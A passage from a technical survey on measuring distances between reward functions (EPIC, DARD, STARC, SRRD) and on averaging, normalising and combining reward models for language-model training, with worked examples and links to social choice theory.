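| Y to Y | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical forms over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen set of weighted steps. The Pearson distance between these two rewards would be 0.29 without the canonical form, but their EPIC distance is 0, as it is for any two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling.

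The formula for EPIC distance doesn't use the transition probabilities. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a longer route to avoid a fall. Training an agent in the grid without slipping would suggest that the rewards are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

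Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret. If a developer follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A, the regret under R_A is at most

16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward. K says how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do: neither policy may take any step, at any time, with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it.

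For simplicity, consider a single prompt. Let a and b be the two rewards, each shifted to mean 0 and scaled to standard deviation 1. If b ranks one policy above another, a can favor the other policy by at most the sum of the average absolute differences between a and b under the two policies. That average is at most 2D under the coverage distribution, and so at most 2KD under each policy. The sum is therefore at most 4KD, in units of the standard deviation of the true reward.

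The bound holds in any environment, including untested ones, but it is often too loose to be useful. With nine states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 324, which makes 16K more than 5,000. There is also no matching lower bound. If the agent moves to a random state whatever action it takes, regret is zero however far apart the rewards are.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC against two alternatives of their own. One correlates the returns of whole episodes, and the other searches among equivalent rewards for the closest pair. On a task where an agent moves along a line, EPIC put equivalent rewards less than 0.001 apart, while the alternatives put one such pair 0.56 and 0.58 apart. The search took 31 hours, and a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

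In a second task, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Rewards were learned by four methods, and each learned reward was compared with the true reward using the distance measure, then used to train new agents. The coverage distribution for the distances came from random behaviour, an expert, or a mixture of the two. Another reward, called Mirage, was designed to make the distance measure fail. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

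| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | True return | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
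| Mirage | 0.017 | < 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Distance predicted return well for the learned rewards, even after the wall moved, but not for Mirage. Measured on random or expert behaviour, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any learned reward was, yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Measuring distance on a mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the problem, because agents in the mixture sometimes went round the wall and then wandered off.

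### DARD and impossible steps

EPIC's canonical form averages rewards over random pairs of states, most of which are not possible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A neural network isn't trained on steps like this, so the rewards it assigns to them are more or less arbitrary, and EPIC includes those rewards in its averages.

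Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw realistic next states:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

Here S' is a state that could follow s, and S'' is one that could follow s'. Only the last term still contains unrealistic steps, because S'' might not be reachable from S'. However, S' and S'' are usually close together. The potential cancels as before.

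Wulfe and colleagues first checked their diagnosis with a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A network trained to copy the shaped reward produced good agents, but its distance was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. When they trained the same kind of network on impossible steps as well, the EPIC distance fell to 0.01.

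The second task, moving a simulated robot arm, is a harder test because one learned reward produced good agents (an average return of 82) and another produced bad ones (33). EPIC, measured on random behaviour, put the bad reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than the good one (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, but only narrowly, with distances of 0.064 for the bad reward and 0.050 for the good one, which give little indication of how much the agents' returns differed.

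DARD needs a good model of the environment, although a learned model worked nearly as well as the real simulator in most tests. It also does poorly where the reward changes smoothly and each step is short, because nearby steps then have almost the same reward and DARD mostly measures noise.

### STARC

EPIC and DARD remove differences due to shaping and scaling, but two rewards can also differ by S'-redistribution and still rank all policies the same way. *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances that removes all three kinds of difference.

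- A *canonicalisation function* c is a linear function that changes a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways.
- An *admissible metric* m is a distance that stays within constant factors of a norm. (A norm is a measure of length, such as the Euclidean one.)
- A *STARC metric* is d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) is c(R) divided by its length, or zero if c(R) is zero.

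One canonicalisation function, Value-Adjusted Levelling, works with any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where the average is over the next states S' that the action can lead to, and V is the value of π under R. The right-hand side is the advantage of the action, which shaping leaves unchanged.

For the delivery robot, let π choose between the stairs and the ramp by a fair coin toss. Under π, the start has value 8 and the landing has value 10. The canonical reward is then 7 − 8 = −1 for the stairs, 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1 for the ramp, and 10 − 10 = 0 for the step from the landing to the door. Replacing the stairs reward with a constant 7 gives the same three numbers, so the distance between the original and modified rewards is zero. EPIC would assign them a nonzero distance, although they rank all policies the same way in this building.

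Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Suppose R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. A distance d is *sound* if, for some constant U,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side of the inequality is the loss, measured by R₁, when a developer relies on R₂ to choose between policies, and max J₁ − min J₁ is the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. A distance is *complete* if, for some constant L > 0, any two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have a pair of policies for which this loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Every STARC metric is both sound and complete. The policies don't need to be optimal, so the upper bound also covers training that stops early.

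These bounds make STARC unique up to constant factors. Let d be the STARC distance, and let w be the largest possible loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Soundness means that w is at most Ud, and completeness means that w is at least Ld, so d lies between w/U and w/L. Any other distance with both properties also lies between constant multiples of w, and therefore between constant multiples of d.

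In the table for three responses, w divided by the distance ranges from 1 to about 1.9. For one prompt, the Pearson distance equals the version that Skalse and Abate adopt as their standard, which runs from 0 to 1. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC significantly, which is right for proofs that ignore constant factors. In practice, the constants depend on the environment and can be huge, and two distances that stay within a constant factor of each other can still rank two learned rewards differently.

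### The case against EPIC, and for it

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's regret bound depends on the size of the reward instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. A reward can be very large at individual steps even when every policy earns nearly the same on average.

Suppose an agent chooses between two bets on a fair coin. Under the true reward, bet A gives 1,001 for heads and −999 for tails, while bet B gives 1,000 and −1,000. The learned reward swaps these values between the bets. Both rewards have nearly the same large gap between heads and tails, so the EPIC distance between them is only about 0.0005. But on average A is better by 1 under the true reward and worse by 1 under the learned one, so an agent that optimizes the learned reward picks the worse bet. STARC averages over the coin flip, which cancels the large swings, and puts the two rewards at the maximum distance.

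They also criticise DARD because it has no proven regret bound and can still depend on impossible steps. In their counterexample, an agent cycles through three states in a fixed order and earns nothing whatever it does. Two rewards that differ only on impossible steps still have a positive DARD distance.

EPIC has the advantage of not depending on one environment, whereas a STARC distance can change with the environment. For example, the delivery robot's original reward gives −5 for a fall, and a harsher one gives −50. If the robot takes the stairs without falling 80% of the time, the ramp is better under both rewards and their STARC distance is 0. If that rises to 95%, the stairs become better under the original reward, but under the harsher one the stairs are worth only 7 and the ramp is still better. The two rewards then rank all policies in opposite orders, and the standard STARC distance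 is 1.

Skalse and colleagues reply that a developer can calculate STARC for the environment where the agent will work. This helps only if the developer can already sample from that environment. Someone who has to judge a reward before anyone knows where the agent will work has a reason to prefer EPIC, provided that the reward's values on unfamiliar steps are meaningful.

The main experiment in the STARC paper compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. It measured how well each distance correlated with regret, counting only optimal policies. EPIC scored 0.778, DARD 0.782 and the matching STARC metric 0.856. The best choice of norm raised STARC's score to 0.873, while one bad choice cut the score for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. Developers therefore still have a good deal to choose, even though STARC metrics are unique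 up to constant factors.

In larger environments, developers have to estimate the distance from samples, which makes the values hard to interpret. On the robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped version, which should be 0, and 1.71 between a reward and its negative, which should be 2 on their scale. The estimates still put the five rewards in the expected order.

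### When data are sparse

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that STARC needs a value function, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. They keep the approach of EPIC and DARD, which takes less computation, and study what happens when the data contain few of the possible steps. On a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that can only move to a neighbouring square will produce fewer than 400 different steps.

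EPIC's canonical value for a step should not change when the reward is shaped. In an example with eight states and 1,000 random shapings of a reward, the standard deviation of this value for one step was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the steps missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over steps that the data contain. With states drawn this way, the potentials no longer cancel, so Nyanhongo and colleagues add four terms that remove what is left:

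C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s' and s, respectively, in the data. S₃ and S₄ are the starting states and next states across the whole sample. S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively.

The SRRD paper proves an upper limit on the shaping that remains, relative to the size of the reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. This supports SRRD less than it appears to, because the paper's measure divides the remaining shaping by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD and EPIC. Without that division, the limits for SRRD and DARD are equal.

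The experiments are more convincing. On 20 × 20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled steps from a reward and a shaped version of it, and SRRD approached the correct distance of zero with less data than EPIC or DARD. They then used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, including video games, robot demonstrations and hospital records, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. In a simulated drone battle, it identified 78% of agents from one type of learned reward, compared with 64% for EPIC and 65% for DARD. But identifying agents is different from predicting regret, and these results don't show how much a developer would lose by training on the wrong reward.

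### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

All of these distances need a second reward for comparison, and outside benchmarks nobody has the true one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward directly with human judgements. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

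P counts the pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts the pairs tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Each item in a pair can be a single course of behaviour or a gamble over several. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, more than staying parked. Suppose a person's ranking of these four options matches the reward's, except that the person prefers staying parked to the gamble. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Changing the crash's return to −100 makes the gamble worth −1, less than staying parked, and raises the coefficient to 1.

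Without the gamble, the person would agree with both versions of the reward on every pair, so the coefficient couldn't show that −50 was too mild. The coefficient in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) has this limitation because it uses pairs of single trajectories.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping and positive scaling leave the coefficient unchanged in tasks that never end, if everything compared has the same distribution of starting states. They also tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for a small test task. Access to the coefficient raised the rate of choosing a reward that trained a good policy by 41% and cut reported mental workload by a factor of 1.5, compared with seeing only the reward functions. Nine of the 11 preferred having it. The improvements were statistically significant,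 but the study used only one small task, so it doesn't show how well the coefficient would work where people's rankings are harder to collect.

The coefficient also counts every disagreement equally. A reward that misorders one pair out of a hundred scores 0.98 whether that pair is two routes of similar length or a crash and a safe trip.

### How much a small distance promises

Skalse and colleagues point out that testing a learned reward on held-out data guarantees its accuracy only on similar data, and optimising the reward moves the policy away from such data. Mirage is one example of this problem, and a simple calculation shows how extreme it can be.

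Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses, all equally likely under the starting policy. Half have a true reward of 1 and half have −1. The learned reward is correct for all of them except one bad response, which it scores 2. The average error is 0.0003 and the Pearson distance is 0.015. But the best policy under the learned reward always gives the bad response, so regret is 2, the largest possible. STARC's upper bound still holds, but only because its constant U is at least 67 here. With a million responses, U would be at least 667.

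Choosing the best of ten samples is much safer than optimising without limit. It makes no response more than ten times as likely as under the starting policy, so K is 10. By the one-prompt bound, picking with the learned reward instead of the true one loses at most 4 × 10 × 0.015 = 0.6 on average. With unlimited optimisation, K is 10,000 and the bound is 600, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 2. How tightly a given distance bounds the loss therefore depends on how far the developer intends to optimise.

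*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this idea to decide when training should stop. The paper treats rewards as directions and assumes that the learned and true rewards are at most an angle θ apart. (The Pearson distance is the sine of half this angle, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60°.) Each training update changes the policy's visit counts, and this change also has a direction. If that direction is within 90° − θ of the learned reward, the update increases the policy's expected return under every reward that could be the true one. At larger angles, the update decreases the return under at least one of those rewards.

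If a learned reward scores three responses 0, 1 and 2, and the policy starts with equal probabilities, steepest ascent first moves probability from the bottom response to the top one. This continues until the bottom response reaches zero, with one third on the middle response and two thirds on the top. Training must then turn by 60 degrees to move probability from the middle response to the top. If the true reward could be more than 30 degrees from the learned reward, the rule is to stop at the turn.

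Suppose the true reward is 0, 4 and 3, about 44 degrees from the learned reward. The average true reward rises from 2.33 to 3.33 at the turn and would fall to 3 if training continued. But if the true reward is 0, 1 and 2 after all, stopping at the turn leaves the average a third of a point lower than it could have been. The paper acknowledges this loss, and notes that the average would keep rising just past the stopping point under most of the candidate rewards. The rule protects against the worst case, and it requires a limit on the angle, which the developer has to get from a source other than the learned reward.

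### Distances for language models

Researchers have tested these distances mostly on grids, games and simulated robots. Nyanhongo and colleagues list language-model rewards as future work, and Muslimani and colleagues exclude language models from their study.

The calculation would be easy for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt. STARC's canonical form is then the score of a response minus the average score of the policy's responses to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. A developer could sample a few dozen responses to each of many prompts, centre the scores of two reward models in this way, and find the Pearson distance between them. Banerjee and colleagues left open whether their ten reward models' gaps differed only because of scale, and this calculation would answer that. EPIC's formula doesn't carry over so directly, because it needs a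 reward for moving from a finished response to some other prompt, and a reward model can't take that as input.

Distances between reward models are hard to interpret without a true reward, because a developer can only measure how far the models are from one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping models by distance, on the grounds that a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. However, models trained on the same preferences can share the same mistakes.

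Coverage is a greater difficulty, since nobody can sample more than a tiny fraction of the possible responses. For best-of-4, K is only 4, so a distance of 0.025 keeps the average loss below 0.4 standard deviations of the true reward. KL-regularised training can change the probabilities of responses much more. In the earlier example, a β of 0.1 multiplied the odds of one response relative to another by about 22,000. If K were that large, the same guarantee would require a distance below 0.000005.

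## Adding and averaging several reward models

Developers often combine several reward models into one score, because the models make different mistakes or because each covers a different quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A change that does no harm when a reward model is used alone can alter the combined result, because the other models may not change in the same way.

### Sums need a common unit

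In Example 5, Suppes and Zinnes consider the claim that weight plus height is the same for everyone in some group. If one person weighs 60 kg and is 180 cm tall, and another weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall, both sums are 240. With height in metres, the sums are 61.8 and 71.7, so the claim is false. It therefore isn't meaningful when weight and height are on separate ratio scales, or on interval scales, which allow even more changes. It is meaningful on two difference scales, because adding l to every weight and n to every height adds l + n to every sum, so equal sums stay equal.

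The table applies this to two reward models that score responses A and B to the same prompt. Each cell gives the score for A, then the score for B.

| | Original | 5 added to model 1 | Model 1 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 3 | 6, 8 | 2, 6 |
| Model 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Mean | 2.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Minimum | 1, 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.4, 2.4 | 4.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 2 |

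A and B have the same mean reward. Adding 5 to all of model 1's rewards preserves the tie, but doubling them breaks it. The mean of several Bradley–Terry models therefore ranks responses to the same prompt consistently as long as all the models share a fixed temperature, as they do in standard training. Each model's arbitrary constant for the prompt shifts the mean reward of every response by the same amount. If each model had its own unknown temperature, averaging would weight the models arbitrarily.

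Taking the minimum fails even when the models share a temperature. The minimum is higher for B at first, but higher for A once 5 points are added to all of model 1's rewards, although no preference data could distinguish the two versions of model 1. If the models' zeros are far enough apart, the same model always gives the minimum and the others have no effect.

Worse, a variance penalty can lower an option's combined score when one model scores that option higher. After the shift, B scores 8 and 2. If model 1's score for B rose to 9, B's combined score would fall from 0.5 to −0.6. The ranking can also depend on the unit, even when all the models share it. Suppose instead that A scores 8 and 2, B scores 4 and 4, and the penalty is 0.1 times the variance. A is ahead by 4.1 to 4. If every score doubles, the means double but the variances quadruple, and B is ahead by 8 to 6.4. Subtracting a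 multiple of the standard deviation avoids this second problem, but the models still need a common zero.

### How ensemble studies handled the zero

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules from the table in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and used a much larger reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgement. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, the final true reward was up to about 75% higher for best-of-n with an ensemble than with a single model. Without flipped labels, the gain was up to about 30%. With flipped labels, using the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

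Coste and colleagues don't describe a step that gives the five models a common zero, though their results suggest the zeros were already close enough. That is plausible for five copies of one pretrained network trained on the same pairs, but assuming it would be risky for models from different developers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the problem directly. They point out that if models choose different constants for a prompt, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". Their remedy is a small training penalty on

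(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. For a single pair, this moves the midpoint of the two scores to zero and leaves the gap alone. In the table's example, model 1 would then score A at −1 and B at 1, model 2 would do the reverse, and the minimum would be −1 for both responses. The new zero still depends on which responses the data happened to pair, but all the models share it.

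They also pretrained five language models from scratch, so that the members of an ensemble could differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, best-of-n using the mean score of five reward models built this way beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the five shared a pretrained network and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was the worst overall.

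No method of combining scores helps when every reward model makes the same mistake. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

### What normalising removes

A developer can also give the models a common zero and unit after training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, prove that this works if two rewards differ only by a positive factor and a shift. Let R₂ = aR₁ + b, and let R₁ have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then R₂ has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ, so

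(R₂ − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (R₁ − μ) / σ.

The two normalised rewards are identical. Wolf and colleagues normalise rewards to compare a learned reward with the larger model that stands in for people, but they don't describe doing so before combining models. They trained a new reward model on the latest policy's responses in each of four rounds, and then combined the rounds' models by taking the mean or minimum. With small reward models, the mean did no better than the newest model alone. With models about twice the size, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially and came close to the performance of one model trained on all the data so far.

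The proof covers only one shift b for the whole reward, so a developer also has to subtract each prompt's mean reward to remove constants that differ between prompts.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also discard information. Suppose a response wins 88% of votes against another, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, it wins only 69%, and a model trained on those labels will learn a gap of 0.8. A plain mean sensibly gives this noisier model less influence, but normalising would restore its full influence.

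Scores learned from different kinds of data have no common unit to preserve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, average a Bradley–Terry score with predicted ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. This adds log odds to points on a rating scale, and they describe no rescaling step. When they trained the two models separately, the average did worse in best-of-n than an ordinary reward model alone. They blame the weak ratings model, but mismatched units could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

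In another experiment, a small network learned from people's overall preferences between responses how much weight to give each rating. This is a better way to set the units, because people show how they trade off helpfulness and coherence when they choose between a helpful answer and a coherent one.

### Fixing the zero with a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a zero that has a meaning. For each quality i they pick a reference response, and they replace the reward with

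uᵢ(x, y) = log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, reference)).

Any constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels in the difference. Under Bradley–Terry, uᵢ is the log probability that people prefer the response to the reference on quality i. Adding the uᵢ multiplies these probabilities, so if people judge each quality independently, the sum is the log probability that they prefer the response on every quality.

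In the paper's example, one response beats each reference 90% of the time, while another beats the first reference 45% of the time and the second 99%. The raw log odds sum to 4.39 for both responses, because the second response's excellent result on one quality makes up for its poor result on the other. The first response has an 81% probability of beating both references and the second has 45%, so the transformed sum favours the first, more balanced response.

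Wang and colleagues trained chatbots to be both helpful and harmless, and compared their method with the best weighted sum of raw rewards they could find. Summing the transformed rewards produced more responses that beat the starting policy's median on both qualities. A further test, on helpfulness alone, supported the theory. Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since this shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same constant. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference reward did worse than the raw reward, because the curve then bent at an arbitrary point for each prompt.

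The choice of references affects which response ranks higher, as the weights do in a weighted sum. If the first reference in the example had a reward 3 points lower, the balanced response would beat it 99.4% of the time and the uneven one would beat it 94% of the time. Their chances of beating both references would be 90% and 93%, so the uneven response would now be ahead. A reference is still easier to defend than a weight, because people can read it and judge whether it is good enough. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues suggest using a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference.

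### Several rewards in one training run

When developers train a model for several aims at once, they usually add the rewards and use GRPO to normalise the total within each group of responses. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, points out that a reward with a large variance can then dominate the total, even if the developer gave the others substantial weight.

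Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify another way that adding rewards loses information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and a group of two responses, one of which fails both tests. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising within the group, so the other response gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results, so passing one test gives 0.71 and passing both gives 1.41.

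In the tool-use task, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1, so correctness can count up to six times as much as format in a plain sum. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more responses short.

Rescaling or shifting any one of the rewards leaves GDPO's result unchanged, so it passes the test that weight plus height failed. But how much one reward counts relative to another now depends on the group. Suppose the same two responses appear in two groups of eight, and one is correct but badly formatted while the other is wrong but well formatted. If the other six responses are all well formatted and half of them are correct, the difference in format counts about 1.5 times as much as the difference in correctness, and the wrong answer scores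 higher. If half of the other six are well formatted and none is correct, the right answer scores higher.

Developers can set weights on the normalised rewards, but Liu and colleagues found that training often favoured an easy aim whatever its weight. Training worked better when responses earned the easier reward only if they reached a threshold on the harder one. For helpfulness and harmlessness, developers would then have to decide which comes first, instead of how much of one to trade for the other.

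### Arrow, Sen and Harsanyi

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to combine the preferences of different people. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) gives a plain statement of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose we know only how each person orders the options, there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any set of individual orders into one for society. The rule should satisfy three conditions:

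- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, so does society.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of A and B depends only on people's preferences between A and B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all three.

In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still holds when each person has a utility on an interval scale, if we can't compare one person's units with another's. Independence allows the ranking of A and B to depend only on people's utilities for those two options. Changing the zero and unit can turn any pair of utilities into any other pair in the same order. For example, if someone's utilities for A and B are 3 and 1, multiplying by 50 and subtracting 50 makes them 100 and 0. The ranking can therefore depend only on the order in which each person puts A and B, as in Arrow's original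 theorem.

The argument works just as well with reward models in place of people. GDPO does not satisfy independence, so the argument does not apply to it, and the six other responses in the example could reverse the order of the two.

Sums are meaningful if the scales share a unit, even if each scale has its own zero. Reward models with a shared temperature have such a common unit. Most economic work assumes a common unit for people, but *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives one from a definition of when people's utilities are comparable, and argues that the sum then has ethical meaning. The result doesn't cover every combination of preferences, because some don't meet the definition.

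John Harsanyi derived the sum differently in 1955. He showed that if the preferences of each person and of society as a whole satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Doubling one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves the sum unchanged, so equal weights have no meaning until the units of each person's utility are fixed.

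*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem that treats people symmetrically to justify training a chatbot on the sum of its users' utilities. It acknowledges that its own utilities concern definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's concern lotteries. The difference matters if the utilities come from noisy votes. Suppose a choice matters equally to two people. One answers carefully and picks the better response 88% of the time, while the other is distracted and picks it 73% of the time. With the temperature fixed at 1 for both, the estimated utility gaps between the two responses are about 2 and 1, so the sum gives the careful person about twice the influence.

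### What a pooled reward model does with disagreement

Developers usually avoid having to choose units for separate reward models by training one model on everyone's pooled votes, but pooling is itself a voting rule. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites the result that the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

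Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two. But B gets 7 Borda points and A gets 6, so with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the reward model puts B first, though it would put A first if C were removed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that pooling can also give very different results from adding up people's expected utilities.

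In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) object that standard training hides this choice. They match different training losses to different voting rules so developers can choose a rule deliberately.

People who reject conventions about units can choose a rule that needs only votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several alternatives to the pooled model, including *maximal lotteries*, which select a random mix of responses that no other response would beat in more than half of votes. In the example, this rule always returns A, and would do so even if the three people who prefer A to B barely cared and the other two cared a great deal.

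For those who think that intensity should count, this is a serious fault. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that it is legitimate to compare people's utilities when judging voting rules. A common convention gives everyone the same range by setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. But it treats a trivial preference like a desperate one if each is the strongest its holder has. It also breaks independence, because adding an option that one person hates shrinks the gaps between that person's other options. Such conventions are easier to defend as a way of giving people an equal say than as a measure of how much they care.

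The survey also lists MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to protect the worst-off by training for whichever group has the lowest expected reward. Like taking the minimum over an ensemble, this requires the groups' rewards to share a zero as well as a unit. If the rewards come only from comparisons, adding 5 to all of one group's scores can change which group looks worst off, even though nothing about the people in it has changed.

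## Common claims about reward models, tested for invariance

Many other claims in papers and model reports can be reversed by changing the scores in a way that still fits the training data, while similar-looking claims are sound. We can tell them apart by making such a change and checking whether the claim is still true.

Three kinds of change matter for a reward model trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt is always allowed, because the data never determine that constant. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive factor is allowed if nobody knows how noisy the annotators were, or if developers trained the models being compared with different losses. Someone who trusts only the ranking implied by people's choices must also allow any change that preserves the order of scores within a prompt. In the table, each model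 can have its own constants and factor.

| Claim | Constant for each prompt | Positive factor for each model | Increasing change within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores above B on the same prompt | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| An answer to one prompt scores above an answer to another | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| One model prefers A to B by a larger margin than another model does | Survives | Fails | Fails |
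| Reward rose by 40% in training | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| One policy has a higher mean reward than another on the same prompts | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Two models' scores correlate across pooled prompts | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| One model has higher ranking accuracy than another | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Reward peaks at a given distance from the starting policy | Survives | Survives | Fails |

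### Scores for different prompts

Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can reverse the order of answers to different prompts, as in the earlier example of cooking and coding. It can also make two models look almost identical when they rank the responses to every prompt in opposite orders. Say model 1 scores the two responses to each of two prompts 0 and 1, and model 2 scores them 1 and 0. The correlation across all four responses is −1. Now add 10 to both models' scores for the second prompt. The scores become 0, 1, 10, 11 and 1, 0, 11, 10, and the correlation is 0.98, although the models still rank each prompt's responses in opposite orders. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* avoids this problem by using every model to rank the same 7,530 items under a single prompt.

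Comparing scores across prompts can still be useful, but the evidence for it must come from outside the preference data. *Poolwise* tested six public reward models on 1,512 responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% with the highest scores gave an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33.

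The largest drop was for a model trained only on pairwise preferences. Pairwise preferences can't determine these constants, but the ones this model happened to learn were informative about quality on this dataset. This may not be true of other data. On a set of news summaries, the same subtraction made almost no difference for one of the six models. A developer who wants to filter responses across prompts should therefore check the scores against ratings of similar data.

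### Margins in different models

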